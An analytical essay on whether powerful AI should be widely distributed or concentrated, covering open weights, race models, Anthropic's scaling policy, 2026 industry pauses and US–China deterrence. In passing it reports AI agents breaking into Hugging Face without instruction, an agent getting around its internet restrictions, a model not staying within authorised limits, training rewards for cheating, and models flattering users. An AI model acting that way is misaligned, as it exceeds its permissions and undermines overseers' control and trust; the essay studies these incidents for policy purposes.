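Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the founding statement quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). They feared that a single owner, such as Google, might otherwise have a system far more powerful than anyone else's.

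In an interview quoted at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether this plan would also help "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and can together contain the few who aren't, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single very powerful AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk said they had debated the question "quite a bit".

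Altman's comparison assumes that the good majority has time to act. It has time to stop a burglar, who can rob only a limited number of houses before the police arrive, but is much less likely to have time to stop one person from doing irreversible harm in an afternoon. Altman also assumed that people would be able to direct the AI they had.

### The early objections

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, attacked both assumptions within a week. He imagined a group of idealists in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. The bomb destroys half the world if it is built incorrectly, and someone soon makes that mistake.

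Alexander then described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for years before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on the same day. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how soon the AI is switched on.

He accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because the main danger would then be who owns it. He was more worried about a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human within weeks. He argued that evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but that hominids needed only tens of thousands of years more to get to nuclear weapons. In a hard takeoff, giving everyone an AI would achieve little, since there would be almost no time to use it.

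The years since 2015 have looked more like Alexander's slow case. Several companies have comparable models, and open-weight models follow within months. A sudden jump is still possible, but anyone whose argument relies on one needs to explain why the pattern will change. His point about carelessness has held up better, because users can remove the safeguards from models they download.

Bostrom (2016) analyzed openness in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in Global Policy in 2017. He separates the control problem from the *political problem* of getting whoever controls advanced AI to use it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem by making it harder for a small group to keep the benefits for itself. But it makes the control problem worse, because a developer whose rivals have the same algorithms can't build up much of a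 lead. If a safety mechanism takes six months to install, or makes the AI a hundred times slower, a developer who is only two months ahead may skip it.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. He points out that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect other hominid species. Openness might even reduce diversity, because developers who build on the same published code may all inherit the same flaw.

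Openness also affects who is likely to build the most powerful system. In a deliberately simple model, Bostrom supposes that building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher has any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has had a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* researchers has had it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to have had all the ideas.

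Suppose *r* is 0.01, the group has 20 researchers and they work for ten years. Then *p* is about 9.5% and *q* about 86%. If everyone works in secret and the AI needs five ideas, the group is about 62,000 times as likely as the individual to succeed. If other people have published four of the ideas, the group is only nine times as likely. Publishing therefore helps prevent monopoly, but it also gives a small, careless group a much better chance of finishing first.

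If computing power is scarcer than ideas, openness instead favours the governments and companies that can afford the most hardware. This seems closer to today's situation, given the cost of training a leading model.

Bostrom also saw benefits, since safety research may gain more from outside help than other research does. Developers can easily fool themselves about the safety of their own systems. He was more confident about the value of sharing safety methods and goals than of sharing code.

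Supporters of openness worried instead about secrecy. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that he wanted overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. He argued that secrecy would not make Dr. Good any more careful, and would make it harder for the public to find out that he was really Dr. Amoral.

### What OpenAI did next

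On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, emailed the others about Alexander's essay; Willison (2024) reproduces part of the email. Sutskever accepted that, if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous builder with enough hardware. He suggested that OpenAI "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI, but he thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short term. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024).

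Within a month of announcing OpenAI, its leaders had privately narrowed what they meant by "open". They now meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that OpenAI didn't have to share the science.

The need for money pushed the company in the same direction. In 2017 its leaders calculated that computing power would require billions of dollars a year. Musk wanted to control the for-profit company that would raise the money. OpenAI says it refused because giving one person unilateral control would go against its mission. In 2019 it set up a company that capped investors' profits. OpenAI published this history during a legal dispute with Musk, so the account is hardly neutral. Metz (2024) reported that Musk sued in February 2024, alleging that the company's close relationship with Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology. OpenAI denied the allegation.

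OpenAI later returned to open weights, to a limited extent. After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". In August 2025 it released two models, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI still kept secret the training data and methods behind its most advanced models.

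Altman still makes the founding argument. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports his view that it would be "very, very bad" for a single company or government to control AI. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google also signed a letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the only major developer of leading models that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it.

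Broad access to a company's product is a weaker protection than the one Altman described in 2015. A hospital that uses OpenAI's models over the internet depends on OpenAI's permission, and the company can change the model for all its customers at once. If OpenAI itself became the danger, those customers could not use its models against it. But OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses its service, while nobody can cut off someone who has downloaded a model.

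### Technologies that favour defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses more on which technologies people develop than on who holds them. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up the development of technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people check claims online.

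D/acc aims to change the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. Buterin argues that people who can defend themselves easily don't need to submit to a powerful protector. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped small communities govern themselves.

This plan is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment or agree on who can be trusted with AI. But many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, is useful to engineers who fix them and to thieves who exploit them.

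In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested supplementing defence by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. He presents this as a last resort, but it would require a lot of the central control his plan is meant to avoid.

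Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position from a different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when models improve quickly. They prefer resilience to *non-proliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few. They think non-proliferation is hard to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and that it creates single points of failure.

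They also argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email might be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, depending on who sends it and what it links to. The best defences are therefore often outside the model, in spam filters, web browsers and office procedures such as phoning a supplier before paying.

The argument about defences outside the model is convincing, but the argument about slow change is weaker for misuse. A hospital takes years to adopt new software because it has budgets, regulators and patients to consider, while a criminal gang has no such constraints. If attackers adopt AI in weeks and defenders take years, the defenders' slow adoption makes the danger worse.

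### Naam's plural AI

Ramez Naam, a technology investor and science fiction author who spent 13 years at Microsoft, is one of the most direct advocates of wide access to AI. In *Plural AI*, a November interview, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing how its government lied to people.

Naam considers AI an information technology, closer to the printing press than to nuclear weapons. In 1501 the pope wanted full control over printing presses because they could spread evil books as well as useful ones. Martin Luther soon used them to break the Church's monopoly. Naam expects people in power to call any technology dangerous if it gives ordinary people more power.

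Naam contrasts this plural future with a singleton built by the most trustworthy people, "who also happened to get there first". He is right that this would be quite a coincidence, because speed and trustworthiness are different qualities, and careful testing slows a developer down.

He thinks competition between several closed developers is already much safer than having only one, and that open models add further protection. He expects that such competition can last because customers can switch language models easily, whereas switching operating systems means replacing all the programs that run on them. He would also like developers to use their AIs to check one another's AIs. On misuse, he says that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed cures could lead to totalitarianism.

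The comparison with printing is flawed because a printing press does nothing until someone operates it, while AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". He deserves credit for naming a condition, but the words "by itself" exclude the case that worries many opponents of open weights, in which a small group uses a model to cause a catastrophe. The condition would also need a test that developers can run before they release a model, because they can't recall the weights afterwards.

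### Using competition law

Easy switching keeps a market competitive only if customers have rivals to switch to. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed applying rules that governments have long used for railways, banks and telephone networks. For example, a government could stop a company that rents out computing power from owning an AI developer that competes with its customers. It could also require the company to serve every developer on equal terms. Regulators can already block mergers, and the US Federal Trade Commission has studied Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

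These rules can keep owners separate, which matters most if the danger is that one owner will abuse its power. They do much less to make the systems different, because independent companies can still train on the same data.

Some policies that help competition may also make models more alike. The industry letter on open weights defends *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This lets a small company catch up cheaply, but its model may inherit the larger model's mistakes. A competition regulator would count the company as a new rival even though its model might be close to a copy.

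Competition law can also hinder safety because it restricts agreements between competitors. Developers might hesitate to agree on joint tests or a delay because a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Governments could solve this with a narrow exemption that doesn't cover agreements on prices or customers.

### When one holder is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the most serious challenge to spreading AI widely. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

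His main example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb requires uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before physicists studied the question. They might have found that anyone could make a bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Nearly everyone would have chosen not to make one, but a few people among billions would have, and they could have destroyed many cities.

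The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Governments today can't reliably solve global problems together or stop small groups from acting in secret. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, he thinks protection might require extremely effective policing, and he imagines everyone wearing a device that records what they do. He recognises that a government could abuse such a system, which is what Naam fears.

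Some arithmetic shows how the number of holders matters. Suppose each holder of a dangerous AI has a 1% chance per year of trying to cause a disaster, independently of the others. Defences stop some of these attempts. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then:

| Holders | No defences | Defences stop 9 in 10 | Defences stop 999 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
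| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Virtually certain | Virtually certain | Over 99.99% |

Going from 10 holders to 1,000 multiplies the expected number of attempts by 100, so the share that get through must fall by a factor of 100 to keep the risk the same. In the table, 1,000 holders are as safe as 10 only if wide access improves the defences from stopping 90% of attempts to stopping 99.9%. Advocates of plural AI need a reason to expect an improvement that large, at least for disasters that a single holder could cause.

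The table understates the case for both restricted and wide access. It assigns every holder the same risk, but a developer that chooses its first ten customers carefully can probably keep their risk well below 1%. It also leaves out the chance that one of those ten will use its advantage to seize power, which wide access is supposed to prevent.

Spreading AI widely gives it to both defenders and attackers. More defenders help in the same way that extra auditors protect the payments office, where a forgery has to get past all of them. More attackers add to the danger, as with any dangerous technology, because one is enough to cause a disaster. How well spreading AI works depends largely on how much damage one successful attacker can do before the defenders respond.

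### Cyber security as a test

Software should be one of the best cases for spreading AI widely, because engineers can copy a fix to every computer at almost no cost and use verification to rule out some kinds of flaw permanently. Naam expects defenders to win in the long run, but he expects break-ins to get worse first because attackers adapt faster than organisations can protect themselves.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how this can happen. America's National Security Agency had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret so that it could exploit it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March. A month later, a group that had obtained the agency's attack tool published it, and on 12 May, 59 days after the fix came out, criminals used the tool to lock hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's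 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services.

WannaCry is a problem for both sides. The tool came from the sort of powerful, secretive institution that is supposed to keep dangerous technology safe. But once the tool was public, the fix didn't protect the many organisations that hadn't installed it.

Developers now restrict some models partly to give defenders a head start. Anthropic has limited access to Claude Mythos, and Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. The head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, so we can roughly estimate its length from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

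Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts this lag at about 4.4 months. It uses METR's measure, which is the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. The best closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. That is 0.8 of a doubling, and the task length for closed models doubles about every 5.5 months, so open models are about 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months behind. Mozilla promotes open models, but the research organisation Epoch AI gets a similar estimate of about four months using a different index. Casper and Mindermann's wider range of 3 to 12 months includes both figures.

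That isn't much time. If engineers take a month to find a flaw and another month to write and test a fix, users have about ten weeks to install it, only slightly longer than they had before the WannaCry attack. The lag may also be different for hacking than for general ability.

The hardware needed to run large open models makes attacks a little harder. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A gang could rent suitable machines, though, and a government could easily buy them. Attackers also don't always need open weights. Naam points out that many current attacks come from people who trick closed models into ignoring their safeguards.

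A head start for a few companies also protects only the software they check. If Microsoft has early access and fixes Windows, a hospital in Leeds benefits without ever using the model, but nobody in the small group will examine the booking system that the hospital's own staff wrote 15 years ago. Naam's case for broad access is strongest for systems like this, because there are far too many of them for a few chosen companies to check.

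The evidence doesn't settle whether defenders will eventually gain. Casper and Mindermann report a rise of over 1000% in real vulnerabilities found in some critical software, which shows that AI can find flaws much faster but not that people are fixing them faster. A known but unfixed flaw may be more dangerous than one nobody knows about. Researchers would need to compare how long organisations take to install fixes with how long attackers take to exploit the same flaws, and to track the damage from successful attacks. Naam's forecast that things will get worse before they get better is hard to test unless he says when the improvement should begin.

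For most software, the best policy is probably to restrict access to the model briefly and then release it widely. The companies that maintain the most widely used programs can use the first few months to fix them, and everyone else then needs the model to check their own systems. Once attackers have comparable open models, a much longer restriction would mainly disadvantage the defenders who obey it.

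### Why biology is different

In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain and the United States didn't authorise the first vaccines tested in large trials until December. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Most of the delay came from testing, manufacturing and distributing the vaccines. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days. A software company can send a fix to a billion computers overnight, but nurses have to inject people one at a time.

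Attackers face physical obstacles too. They need a laboratory, DNA that suppliers can refuse to sell them, and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. But an attacker only has to overcome these obstacles once, while defenders may have to protect billions of people from something that spreads by itself. Bostrom's paper on openness warned about this situation, in which one organism is cheap to make and extremely expensive to stop.

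OpenAI tested its two open-weight models for this danger before releasing them in 2025. According to Outlook Business, the company found a slight increase in biological risk, but the models didn't reach its "high capability" threshold even after further training. That was a reasonable basis for releasing those two models, but it is little evidence about the risk from the much stronger open models that other companies have published since.

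Buterin's defensive technologies are especially valuable here because some of them work against diseases that nobody has identified yet. Better ventilation removes many kinds of germs from the air, and stockpiled masks don't need to be redesigned for each new virus. But installing ventilation in schools and offices takes years, so a four-month head start is too short. Governments would have to pay for it well before any developer had a dangerous model to release.

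Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of an open model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed about as well as before on other subjects, and they resisted retraining on 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of the missing material. If this works for much larger models, developers could publish weights that help people secure their software without giving the same help to someone making a pathogen. Filtering wouldn't stop a person who already has the dangerous information, because the models could still use it if that person put it in a prompt.

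## Races and deterrence between laboratories and states

A developer that wants to filter its training data or test a model for another three months has to consider what its rivals will do in that time. Competition between owners is supposed to stop any one of them from dominating the rest, but it also gives each a reason to hurry.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

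Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two laboratories, *e* and µ are both 1, and neither laboratory knows how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, there is no disaster and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of winning without a disaster is 0.9 × 59.5%, or about 53.6%. Both laboratories therefore have an incentive to cut safety. They stop when both reach 0.5, because a further cut to 0.4 would reduce a laboratory's chance of winning safely from 25% to 23.8%. The risk of disaster is then 50%, and each laboratory is half as likely to win safely as it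 was when both took full precautions.

For *n* teams, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting a rival win, where *s* is the safety level they all share. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With *e* and µ still at 1, the risk is 67% for three teams and 80% for five. With only two teams, halving the enmity removes the risk.

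Information can make the race more dangerous. If each laboratory in the example knew its own capability, whether or not it also knew the other's, the risk would rise from 50% to 67%. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a laboratory that is ahead by 0.2 adopts a safety level of 0.2.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capabilities. Weak teams then take the most risks, and a large field is less likely to have a weak winner. If µ is 6 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. In most other cases Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams are safer, so they suggest encouraging groups to merge.

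That advice conflicts with the plural approach, and the model can't resolve the conflict because it leaves out what a winner might do with its power. It also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome. If several companies finish within months of each other and can contain one another's failures, both the prize for winning and the damage from an accident are smaller. The percentages illustrate a real incentive, but they are not forecasts.

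### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an attempt to resist that incentive. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

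Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by an insider who takes "significant responsibility" for it, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It also acknowledges that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was more binding than it was.

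The new condition resembles the race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But the model also gives a laboratory a reason to keep a promise of full safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate what happens if one laboratory publicly binds itself to such a promise, but their assumptions are enough to do so. In the two-laboratory example, the other laboratory's best response is to raise its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to take such large risks to win. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The laboratory that made the promise also benefits, since its chance of winning safely rises from 25% to 33%.

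With two rivals, the promise greatly reduces the laboratory's chance of winning safely, from 11% to less than 4%. The rivals still have to race each other, so they raise their safety levels only from 0.33 to about 0.48, and the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 50%. Anthropic has more than one serious rival, so its reluctance to pause alone is understandable. But the same calculation shows that pausing alone can make everyone somewhat safer, even when the company that pauses loses.

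A promise also has to be believable to have this effect. If a company can withdraw a promise when competitors ignore it, the promise gives them little reason to slow down.

### The pauses that happened anyway

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, the company and OpenAI both paused some of their work. On 18 August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding what they do) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

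In late September, OpenAI paused more of its work, including other training and tool use by its most capable models, after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that a leading company will accept a delay when its own systems misbehave in ways it can't ignore. In the race model, an unsafe team discovers its mistake only after it wins. Real companies also have smaller accidents along the way, which can embarrass them, expose them to lawsuits and give them a selfish reason to be careful. But the pauses were partial, and most lasted weeks. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year while a rival caught up, or because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident.

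### Calls to slow down together

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

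He says that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models can, so he thinks an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to slow down rather than stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
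2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei says some forms of the second would need government support because of legal obstacles. He also links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees on the same theme. Employees have some power because companies compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies nearly always become more interested in a practice once a few recruits have done this.

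Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It could plausibly spread practices that cost little and that job applicants can see. Slowing down costs much more, and it may reduce the value of the shares those applicants hope to receive. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence if it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence by doing so itself. If Anthropic's standards are too low, as he believes, getting competitors to match them doesn't justify speeding up the field.

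In November Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law combining risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz asks how the company would find that out. The question is fair because someone outside the company should be able to test whether the condition for stopping has been met.

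### Who wants to keep going

Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's September essay and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk supported the essay too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He said companies could still keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would limit misuse, but it would give less protection against agents that escape from a laboratory's own computers, as OpenAI's did.

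The two governments that matter most, America's and China's, both rejected the proposed slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion because Amodei, the Indian Express reports, also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that it can't overtake America and its allies during a slowdown. An agreement that keeps every competitor in its current place appeals much more to the leader than to anyone else.

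The same problem exists between companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Its motives don't make Amodei's warning false, but they are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to decide how fast it should go.

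The White House chose to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

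The accord shows that fierce rivals can agree on a common list of precautions within weeks of a serious incident. But it is voluntary, and none of its four layers limits the speed of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common, government-appointed auditor, so a company could look for a lenient auditor. The Super Intelligence Force, a government body, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

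### Competing to find faults

Two companies racing to build the most capable model each have a reason to skip tests. Competing to find faults in each other's models gives them a reason to test their own.

If an inspector could hold both laboratories in the race model's example to a safety level of 0.9, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%, and each laboratory's chance of winning safely would rise from 25% to 45%. Both would prefer an enforced rule to an open race, though neither would follow it alone. The inspector should report on precautions but reveal as little as possible about capabilities, because in the model, knowing how close a rival is makes the race more dangerous.

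In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or agreed with them when they shouldn't have.

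OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following their standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but in some tests they resisted attempts to get around safeguards less well than o3. On questions designed to expose factual errors, the Anthropic models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

Each company published weaknesses in its competitor's models and some unflattering comparisons with its own. A second set of tests is especially useful because a developer can easily train a model to do well on the tests it already has. But these models are now old, and testing finished models couldn't reveal much about their training, where OpenAI later found rewards for cheating. Two companies that review each other every year may also learn to go easy on each other, like the bridge designers who review each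 other's work.

Embedded evaluators could see more, and they have no competing model to sell. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A rival's staff would probably get even less. The best arrangement may be to let rivals test each other's finished models and reserve the training records for independent evaluators, who should be able to publish what they find.

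### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments can't easily inspect each other's laboratories, but they can threaten to attack them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, say they think such threats could prevent any state from using AI to dominate the others. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

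The argument for deterrence starts with a state that sees a rival about to build superintelligence. The state may not survive if the rival loses control of it, and may be at the rival's mercy if the rival keeps control, so it has a strong reason to disable the project first. Each side knows this about the other, so neither should try to build superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up.

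A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 points, the present balance at zero and a failed attempt at −50. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of being stopped is below two-thirds. Suppose also that rivals have a 90% chance of detecting the project in time, a 90% chance of being willing to attack and an 80% chance of succeeding if they do. The chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, which is just too low to deter the attempt. A threat can therefore fail to deter even when each step it depends on is likely to succeed.

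*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are designing medicines or training a superintelligence. A breakthrough in algorithms might not be visible at all. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI-assisted inspections, which might check what a project is doing without revealing its secrets. Such inspections would help, but governments that trusted each other enough to allow them would have less need for sabotage.

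The threat also needs a clear limit, so that governments know what will provoke an attack. The start of self-improvement would be hard to use as that limit because it has no clear date. Amodei already describes recursive self-improvement as "starting to happen" across the industry, and it has arrived gradually, as AI does more of the work. A government could instead choose a numerical limit, such as the amount of computing power in one project, but rivals could stay just below it and use better algorithms.

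Escalation is the most serious problem. Possible attacks range from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep physical attacks as a last resort, and they recommend building data centres far from cities so that fewer people would die in an attack. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if laboratories become very hard to hack, only missiles will be left, and deterrence will become dangerously unstable. Laboratories have strong reasons to become harder to hack, including the need to guard against thieves and their own AI agents, so better control of AI could make deterrence more violent.

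Building data centres in remote places reduces deaths from an attack, but it doesn't stop the victim from retaliating. It might even make an attack more tempting, because the attacker would expect fewer deaths.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites historical sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that governments will sabotage a weapon they fear. They are weaker evidence that sabotage works, since North Korea now has nuclear weapons. They also did not involve mutual deterrence, in which both sides hold back because each can do the same to the other.

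Governments could also mistake an accident for an attack. Hugging Face spent days investigating a break-in without knowing whose AI agents were responsible. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese AI company, Beijing might conclude that Washington had begun sabotaging its projects, and might respond in kind. Under MAIM, governments therefore need a quick way to tell each other what has happened.

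### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily called the exchanges candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

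Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Both countries could accept these modest aims while continuing to compete.

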